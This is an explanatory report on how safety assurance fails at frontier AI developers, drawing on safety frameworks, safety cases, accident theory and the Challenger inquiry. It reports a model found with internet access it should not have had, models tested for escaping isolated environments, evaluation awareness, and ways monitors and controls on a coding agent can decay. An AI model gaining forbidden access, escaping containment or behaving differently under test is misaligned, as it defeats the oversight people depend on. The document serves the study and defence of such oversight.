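# Failures of Safety Assurance in Frontier AI Development: How They Spread and What Warns of Them

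## What safety assurance is and who depends on it

Safety assurance means the tests, safeguards, reviews and arguments that give people grounds to believe a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear power and aviation have practised it for decades. In artificial intelligence it is only a few years old, and most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A fairly small group of companies develops these models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help a person attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and a model that acts on its own can do unintended damage.

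Few people outside the developer can check a model for these dangers. Users, companies and governments mostly trust the developer's reasons for calling it safe, which are sometimes wrong. An assurance failure exists when people believe a system is safe on grounds that do not hold, whether or not harm follows. It starts when the belief becomes unfounded, which may be months before anyone is hurt.

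### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers a model's progress from research to use by employees and then release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a news summary of the document. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter, an isolated test environment or monitoring.

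Developers first check a model while it is still in training. They use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, to look for particular dangers, such as skill at finding security holes. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff set in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a new level of danger. A low score helps rule that level out. If the score is high, the company looks at further evidence before concluding that the model has reached that level. This evidence can include red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and more expensive tests by outside groups.

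OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do, because prompts and surrounding software keep improving. A lower bound cannot rule out greater abilities, so a low score is reassuring only with a safety margin, and the size of that margin is a matter of judgment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, makes that judgment harder because the model may behave differently in the test. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a capability threshold simply because it could not rule it out.

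Safeguards at this stage mainly keep models contained. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, has teams of models try to escape their isolated environments, and monitors everything its frontier research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge during development itself, which is a reason to start this early.

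Employees get the model next, with access to the internet and company systems, so OpenAI first tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors detect unsafe actions. Outsiders have seen little of this stage. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. That is starting to change at OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that began work inside the company in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

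Developers decide whether to release a model under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, recommends that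 OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. That power is a concern because the people who can reject the safety advice are also responsible for the company's sales.

The developer releases a system card with the model to report its evaluations and safeguards. For many outsiders, this document is the main evidence they will ever see, but it often provides little information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research with advisers from 30 countries, cites work showing that evaluation reports omit details and are hard to interpret.

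After releasing a model, developers use automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for misuse, and they also learn of problems from support tickets, regulators and the press. OpenAI counts such findings as evidence for its risk assessments. But Bengio and colleagues report that even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a firm can leave its safety justification unchanged while another department accumulates evidence against it.

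### How many companies have a framework

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and more than half of the frameworks date from 2025. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, either at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 or since. An older list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among those that had not yet done so. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling both companies, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, to publish a full framework.

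The twelve companies' safety frameworks vary considerably. All twelve describe protections for released models, but only nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to tests that try to bring out everything a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is harsh for so young a field, and the scores measure written commitments, which may be more or less than what companies do. Still, they give little reason to take the existence of a framework as a sign that the risks are under control.

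Frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, and a fifth after that. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a red line. A customer who last read one of these frameworks in 2025 may be relying on a commitment that no longer exists.

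### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It covers one frontier model, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: a claim ("objectives" in the paper), an argument, evidence and a scope.

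In their sketch, a company wants to offer a model to anyone with a free online account. It claims that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. It argues that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because its abilities stay below certain red lines. As evidence, it supplies evaluation results, experts' reasons for where they drew those lines, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. The case covers the model as the company runs it, with a monitor that flags suspicious use to staff, and allows for about a year of progress in prompting and surrounding software. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the company has to write a new case.

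A safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Each part of the case can fail separately. The test results may be accurate, for example, but the red lines may be in the wrong place. Or the whole case may be correct at release, but another firm then retrains the model, which puts it outside the case's scope even though the document hasn't changed.

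Some critics say safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues grant that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one step. AI safety cases tend to be written after development and to rely on tests having found nothing bad. The danger is "paper safety", in which the document only justifies a decision already made.

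The sketch above is open to this charge, since nearly all its evidence comes from examining the finished model. But the comparison with engines is limited. An engineer can calculate much of a part's behaviour from its design, and nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network, so careful decisions in training give less certainty than they would in designing a turbine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, partly adopts the engineers' approach. It calls for structured safety documentation before any run of frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, continues. It also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which suggests they are still far off.

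### Unsafe but believed safe

A safeguard failure is an event, such as a filter letting a dangerous request through or a model getting out of its test environment. These events are common enough that developers plan for them by layering safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If a company knows that its filter sometimes lets dangerous requests through and has allowed for this, its assurance has not failed. Assurance can also fail while every existing safeguard works, because if evaluations miss a dangerous ability, nobody builds a safeguard against it.

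The table separates the state of the system from what people believe about it. "Safe" is short for safe enough for the stated use.

| | People believe it is safe | People do not believe it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | They use it, and their trust does no harm | They delay or restrict something useful |
| The system is unsafe | They use it and drop their guard | They hold it back, repair it or watch it closely |

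Three of the four cells are tolerable. Needless caution wastes time and money, and a known danger at least gets attention. EconoTimes reports, for example, that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in autumn 2026, after monitors caught one with internet access it should not have had. A safeguard had failed, and people's confidence in it was misplaced until the alarm moved the case from the left column to the right.

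The cell "unsafe but believed safe" is the one to worry about, because nothing in it prompts anyone to act. From the inside it looks exactly like the cell above it. People who believe a system is safe give it more access and check it less, so the belief adds to the eventual damage. And the belief travels: one developer's mistake becomes the mistake of everyone who took its word. (Strictly, an assurance failure can also hide in the top left cell, where the grounds are bad and the system happens to be safe anyway. It does no harm until somebody uses the same grounds to clear the next model.)

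### Who takes the developer's word

Anyone who uses, builds on or relies on a model is downstream of its developer. App builders are the closest to the developer. A firm that builds a tutoring service on a frontier model can test the service's answers, but it reaches the model through the developer's interface and cannot see the training or the internal monitoring. It is also unlikely to employ anyone who could test whether the model helps with biological weapons. The firm's business customers are one step further removed. A school that buys the tutoring service may not know which model it runs on, and the assurances it gets are probably the developer's, passed on by the firm.

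A firm that fine-tunes a model, training it further on new data to suit it to a task, ends up with a different model from the one the developer evaluated, often with the old system card still attached. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse some built-in protections. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the original developer has no control over such changes.

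Regulators depend on developers by design. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify it. New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). This arrangement makes sense while the technology is changing so fast, but it means that regulators hold a company to a document the company wrote. The protection it gives depends on how well the government verifies the evidence, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to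 strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Governments are also customers. The Future of Life Institute notes that several developers that once banned military applications now seek defence partnerships. A state may therefore rely on the same evidence from a developer both when it passes laws about a model and when its armed forces use that model.

From a single developer, an assurance failure can reach all these people by five routes:

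1. One model runs behind many products, so a flaw that the developer missed turns up in all of them at once.
2. A firm that derives a new model from an existing one can inherit the flaws along with the abilities.
3. Institutions accept the developer's claim and repeat it in their own contracts, approvals and rules, until what looks like several independent checks is one check several times over.
4. A developer that trains or tests its later models with the same faulty process passes the fault on to each of them.
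5. A model that others depend on can disappear overnight, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026 when the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days of release, and its users then have to switch to a substitute they have had no time to check.

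## Theories of how assurance fails while the rules are followed

An organisation can hold every review its procedures require, collect every signature and still be wrong about whether its system is safe. Sociologists and engineers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. Five of their theories are most relevant here, and researchers have recently begun applying some of them to AI developers.

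### Five accounts

The sociologist Barry Turner's 1976 article *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* draws on public inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain over an eleven-year period. It describes an incubation stage, in which warning signs accumulate unnoticed until some event sets off the disaster. Choo's *Organizational Disasters* (2008) attributes this stage to poor handling of information. People filter warnings out or fail to recognise them, so problems build up. This account is easy to confirm after a disaster, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick the one relevant memo out of thousands. Organisations that never had a disaster probably have such memos too, but public inquiries don't examine them.

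Charles Perrow, writing after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident in any system with two properties, however good the staff. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

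In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) found that Perrow's theory fits the accident records of whole industries poorly. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He placed manufacturing at the safe end, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues still accept that complexity makes accidents more likely, but they object that Perrow rated industries as a whole, when even two nuclear reactors can differ greatly in design.

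In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts how a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger led to the idea of normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed. Engineers find something unexpected, analyse it, judge the risk acceptable and carry on. After another success, that judgment becomes a precedent, and they accept a slightly larger departure the next time.

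Vaughan thinks three conditions kept this going at NASA. The people closest to the problem came to share a belief that the risk was acceptable. Pressure on cost and schedule made compromises with safety look like ordinary engineering. The third condition, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy, was that the structure of the organisation hid how serious the problem was from anyone who might have stepped in. For example, day-long arguments among engineers had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review.

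Sidney Dekker's theory of drift explains how assurance can fail without a known fault. According to the summary in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), an organisation under sustained competitive pressure moves towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify. Nobody inside the organisation can see the edge. *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* (Wiig et al.) argues that healthcare organisations need continual, systematic assessment to know when they are too close to the edge, and that patients and their families could help as observers.

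Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who led the critique of Perrow, starts from accidents in which nothing broke. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the landing software, following its requirements, registered it as touchdown and switched the engines off too early. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification, and safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, so perfectly reliable parts can make up an unsafe system. Leveson and colleagues see the same problem in organisations. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, separate people made reasonable decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how those decisions would interact.

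Leveson treats safety as a control problem, according to the trade magazine Control. A person or device has to keep the system within safe limits, which takes authority to act, feedback about the system's state and a correct understanding of what is happening. An accident becomes possible when any of these is missing, wrong or late. Aviation offers some support for this view. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the aircraft met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements, where a hazard was missing or underrated.

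The five accounts overlap, but an investigator would look for different things under each one. The last column lists the remedies that follow most naturally from each account.

| Account | What there would be to find before a disaster | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation | Old warnings scattered among people who never compared them | Someone who collects reports from the whole organisation |
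| Normal accidents | Very little, until small faults combine faster than anyone can follow | A simpler design with more slack |
| Normalization of deviance | A known problem and a growing pile of signed approvals | Fresh evidence for every approval, and reviewers from outside the group |
| Drift | Many small, sensible changes in the same direction | Regular measurement against the original limits |
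| Safety as control | A task without an owner, slow feedback, or a hazard missing from the requirements | Clear authority and faster feedback |

### Mistake or gamble

People often explain a disaster by saying that managers knew the danger and took the chance. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. In this model, managers break rules whenever they expect the gain to exceed the penalty. The presidential commission on Challenger reported schedule pressure, overruled engineers and broken rules, all of which fit the model well.

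Vaughan began with the same view but gave it up in the thirteenth month of her research, when she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission thought that a manager who "waived" a launch constraint had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that an extra review had justified an exception. Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct.

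It is less clear how far this extends beyond one case. Vaughan cites an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who knowingly risk lives have good reason not to write it down. Some people certainly do calculate, such as the Ford executives Vaughan mentions, who compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with a figure for the deaths a redesign would prevent.

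A heavier fine may restrain a manager who is gambling, but it does little to restrain one who sincerely believes the system is safe. A compliance audit won't help much either, since the paperwork is in order. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer that faithfully follows its safety framework has complied even if the framework is mistaken.

### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind past disasters now operate together at the leading AI companies.

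One theory is that production pressure reverses the burden of proof. Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay. Eventually staff who urge caution have to show that a model is dangerous, instead of their colleagues having to show that it is safe. Much of what Barkett and colleagues cite for this reversal is theory about AI races, which explains why it might happen more than it shows that it has. There is also evidence against it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a danger threshold because it could not rule that out, which leaves the burden on showing safety, where it should be.

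False assurance from past success is an error of reasoning. If every release carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 35% chance that ten releases in a row caused none. The inference is worse in AI than in most industries because each new model can do more than the last, so the good record comes from less capable systems. When a model passes its evaluations and then causes no visible trouble, the evaluations also seem vindicated, including any that would have missed a danger.

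Structural secrecy arises when safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and different goals, even if no one hides anything. A red team can document a finding but have no power to act on it. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned publicly and said that their companies put products first. People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of the staff, but one of them, Jan Leike, had been OpenAI's head of alignment and was well placed to know whether safety concerns reached the company's leaders.

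The remaining mechanism, erosion of independent oversight, fits AI least well. Oversight must exist before it can erode, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic. The companies run most of their own safety checks and hold most of the expertise. Oversight seems to be growing from this very low base, since there are new state laws and outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI. But it may be growing more slowly than the models are improving.

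The comparison is also difficult because AI developers, unlike NASA, have no mature procedures to drift away from. A practice that would count as a deviation in aviation can become the AI industry's standard from the beginning, in which case there is no drift to detect.

Barkett and colleagues base their claim that the mechanisms are general on *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The review covers 33 studies from healthcare, oil and gas, rail, aviation and other high-risk industries. Sedlar and colleagues sorted what the studies described into seven themes, including production pressure, culture, leadership and a lack of negative consequences, and linked them in a loop. People take a shortcut and nothing bad happens, so the risk feels smaller and the shortcut becomes the baseline for the next one. In one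 rail study, drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, which made trains more likely to pass a stop signal.

The review shows that specialists in many fields recognise the pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern is. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that already used the concept, so accidents that the concept fails to explain were unlikely to be included. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual, fourteen concern healthcare and only one concerns nuclear power. The reviewers did not grade the studies for quality. Structural secrecy and the erosion of oversight are absent from the seven themes, so the review provides much better evidence for production pressure and false assurance than for those two.

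Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence would look the same if AI companies were learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing successive versions of each company's safety policies. If the changes follow new safety findings, the company is probably learning, and if they follow competitive events, it is probably normalizing. But a rival's new model is both a competitive event and new information about what AI can do. The direction of the changes may be more informative than their timing, since a company that is learning should sometimes tighten a rule while its rivals are loosening theirs.

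### A coding agent inside a generic laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hypothetical frontier developer rather than from past disasters. The developer's engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. This generic company is based on the law and on public documents, chiefly developers' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. It has reasonable safeguards, such as restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of new code. The paper examines the risk of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

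They used three methods from systems engineering. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a plan for gaps before anyone relies on it. For each control, the analyst asks who exercises it, over what and with what feedback. The public documents turned out to be fairly detailed about monitoring and access, and much thinner about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, including four tasks with no named owner:

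- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, which California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The documents also don't specify who writes the rules that the access controls, automated tests and isolated environments enforce. They give a named executive the authority to expand deployment temporarily before a full audit, but don't name anyone with the authority to reduce it. People inside the companies may well hold these responsibilities. OpenAI paused its most capable models for eleven days in autumn 2026, so somebody there evidently had the power to do so. But outsiders can't tell from the published policies who that is or what would make them use it.

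Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) develops Leveson's idea of safety as control. The analyst maps who directs whom, then asks how each command could do harm by being absent, wrong or badly timed. In one of the cases Carlucci and colleagues describe, the safety team orders an agent's shutdown after it has already produced something harmful. No component failed, but the alert may have waited in a queue, or the decision may have needed too many approvals. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before it reviews its internal coding agents' sessions, which is fast for an office process but slow compared with the speed of software.

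The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with ordinary variation in how people and machines do their work. Carlucci and colleagues divided the coding work into six activities, from setting policy to merging code, and asked what would happen if several were done laxly, but still acceptably, at the same time. They found four ways a well-designed set of controls could decay.

The most worrying failure is correlated drift. The same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control.

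When the company upgrades the agent to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. The evidence that the safeguards are good enough is then out of date, even though the safeguards themselves have not changed.

Codebase saturation takes much longer. The agent adds code to the codebase, then reads that codebase as context for its next task. After enough rounds, the tests and documentation that engineers use to decide what looks normal reflect the agent's judgments. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it will have the same bias.

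Anchored review affects even careful people. When an agent submits code with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of judging the code independently. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, describes a broader version in which organisations keep human oversight in name but lose the capacity to scrutinise the AI's recommendations.

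The four patterns are hypotheses, and Carlucci and colleagues do not show that any laboratory is decaying in these ways. Their analysis rests on public documents and uses no operational data, although FRAM is a method for observing how people actually work. Other analysts could have drawn a different map, and language models helped suggest some of the scenarios. They also assume that the agent is trying to do its job, so the patterns do not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. A developer could test the hypotheses by tracking a few operating measurements that Carlucci and colleagues recommend.

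### When safeguards share a weakness

Correlated drift matters so much because developers rely on layers of safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. If several safeguards share a weakness, they can all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of problems. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of problems get past all three. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share. These shared misses make up 0.2 × 10% = 2% of all problems, and every one of them gets through. The other misses coincide only by chance, which adds about 0.05%. The total is about 2%, or roughly twenty times the share that gets through when the safeguards fail independently.

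The table shows how many of 10,000 problems get past every safeguard, assuming that a fourth safeguard would share the same weakness.

| Misses with a shared cause | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| One in a hundred | 20 | 11 |
| One in five | 205 | 200 |

A fourth layer of safeguards cuts failures by nine tenths if the layers fail independently, but by almost nothing if a fifth of their misses are shared. In that case, the company would do better to find the shared weakness. Even if only one miss in a hundred is shared, the three-layer system fails twice as often as it would with independent layers.

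A company that tests its safeguards one at a time will never notice that their misses overlap, because each safeguard misses 10% of problems in every row of the table. The overlap appears only when the company runs the same problems through all the safeguards and counts how often they miss the same ones. Even that count will underestimate the overlap if the testers share the blind spot and leave out the relevant problems.

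Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from safety engineering. They argue that a backup of a different design probably makes a system a good deal safer, but engineers cannot assume that it will fail independently of the main system, and the benefit is very hard to quantify. The backup therefore adds more to safety than to justified confidence. People may also offset the extra safety by taking less care. Sedlar and colleagues found reports that workers who see a new protective measure treat the problem as solved and start to skip older precautions.

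Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts. For a coding agent, that might mean denying it any access to the monitoring system, which is more effective than adding a second monitor with the same weakness as the first.

### Organisations that run hazardous technology well

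A rival school of researchers thinks this view is too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They found that staff in these organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. In a crisis, decisions pass to the people who know the work best, whatever their rank. If these habits cause the good record, accidents in complex systems are avoidable, and AI companies could learn to do the same.

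Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits explain the organisations' good safety records. The researchers chose the organisations for those records, so their studies cannot show which practices produced them. (Barkett and colleagues have the opposite problem because they picked three disasters.) The organisations also had unusual advantages. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was either their purpose or easy to put first. The aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises and could cancel flights in bad weather. Air traffic control is not even tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart.

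Frontier AI has none of these advantages. Nobody fully understands how the models work, new ones arrive every few months, and the companies exist to build and sell them. Some of the habits might still transfer. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because aborting is almost always safe. By contrast, the published AI policies that Carlucci and colleagues examined name an authority to expand deployment but none to reduce it. Stopping a coding agent usually loses only some work, so AI companies could probably adopt the carrier's rule with little loss.

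The two schools have argued for decades without resolution, partly because each can cite the same facts as support. A long list of close calls with nuclear weapons may show that the world was lucky, or that the defences were strong. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as complementary, which is reasonable for an engineer who wants ideas from both, but the views lead to different predictions. Perrow's view implies that good habits will make little difference once a system is complex and tightly coupled, while the high-reliability view implies that organisations with those habits should have far fewer accidents than others running equally difficult systems.

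To find out, researchers would have to rate the complexity and coupling of particular designs before looking at their accident records, which is roughly the test Perrow proposed for his own scheme. They would then compare organisations that face similar hazards, some with the habits and some without, including organisations that failed. There are too few frontier developers and serious accidents to do this for AI with any confidence. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common. For each one, an investigator could ask whether a safeguard meant for that danger stopped it with time to spare, or whether somebody happened to notice it. A developer has some claim to be reliable if its safeguards stop nearly all of them, but has mostly been lucky if it depends on people happening to notice.

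## What inquiries found at NASA, Three Mile Island and the Royal Air Force

Official inquiries examined the disasters involving the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor and the British patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230. In each case, the responsible organisations had approved the system, and someone inside them had already described the fault. The inquiries' findings can be used to trace a warning from the person who first wrote it down to the point where it was no longer passed on. Warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster, so what people did with them at the time is more informative than the fact that they existed.

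### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. Putty in front of the rings protected them from the heat. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

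NASA held a series of reviews before every flight. The contractor certified its hardware in writing, Marshall endorsed the certificate, and the shuttle programme's managers in Houston and then headquarters in Washington gave their approval. The reviews for Challenger's last flight ran on schedule and, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned a problem with the O-rings. NASA based its confidence on laboratory tests, ground firings and 24 earlier flights, all of which had returned.

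The Rogers Commission traced the warnings back more than eight years.

| Date | Warning | Who saw it | Why flights went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 1977 | A pressure test shows the joint opening under load instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, calls leaving the design alone "unacceptable" | Marshall and Thiokol | Thiokol doubts that the movement matters |
| January 1978 and January 1979 | Two memos from Marshall's engineers object to the design, the first warning of "catastrophic failure" | The booster's chief engineer at Marshall, and the project manager for the second memo | The Commission finds no reply, and Thiokol apparently gets no copy |
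| November 1981 | The second shuttle flight returns with a partly burned ring | Marshall and Thiokol | Nobody raises it at the reviews for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepts that the second ring may not work as a backup | Managers up to headquarters | Headquarters waives the requirement for a backup, and many managers go on assuming there is one |
| February 1984 | The tenth flight damages rings in two joints | All levels | Tests suggest that the rings can stand more damage than this |
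| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, hot gas has got past the first ring in two joints between segments | Marshall and Thiokol | An 18-page analysis shrinks to one chart for headquarters, without the temperature |
| June–July 1985 | Inspection after an April flight shows that one first ring never sealed and the second had started to burn | Marshall, and headquarters in part | Marshall imposes a formal constraint on launches, then waives it six times in a row |
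| July–October 1985 | Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warns of loss of life, and Robert Ebeling opens a report with "HELP!" | Thiokol's management | A small task force gets little support |

NASA headquarters heard a full history of the damage in August 1985. The Commission thought this history was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the briefing ended with advice that it was safe to continue flying.

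In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's database listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, called this a clerical error. Because their system showed nothing open, the quality staff did not remind anyone of the launch constraint at the final reviews.

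Vaughan later argued that the waivers followed NASA's rules. But those rules also required Marshall to tell Houston about any launch constraint, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not.

### How damage became evidence of safety

The O-rings were not designed to burn at all. When they did, engineers worked out how much burning a ring could withstand. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Relying on that margin of about 5%, headquarters agreed in March 1984 to fly with some erosion. Thirteen months later, the first ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle lost 0.171 inches. The calculation had assumed that this ring would seal, but it never did.

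Marshall blamed the leak test. Before a flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so Marshall raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas went through the holes to the rings. The joints between segments were damaged on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of the flights from the tenth onward, when the higher pressure became standard for those joints.

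NASA had changed other things at about the same time, including the putty, so the figures do not prove that the test was the cause. But engineers at both organisations knew that higher pressure made more holes. The test was meant to give confidence in the seals but was probably damaging them. In July 1985 headquarters nevertheless heard that the higher pressure was the remedy.

The physicist Richard Feynman criticized this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion went only a third as deep as it would have to go before a ring failed. Feynman argued that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred." He compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety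 factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

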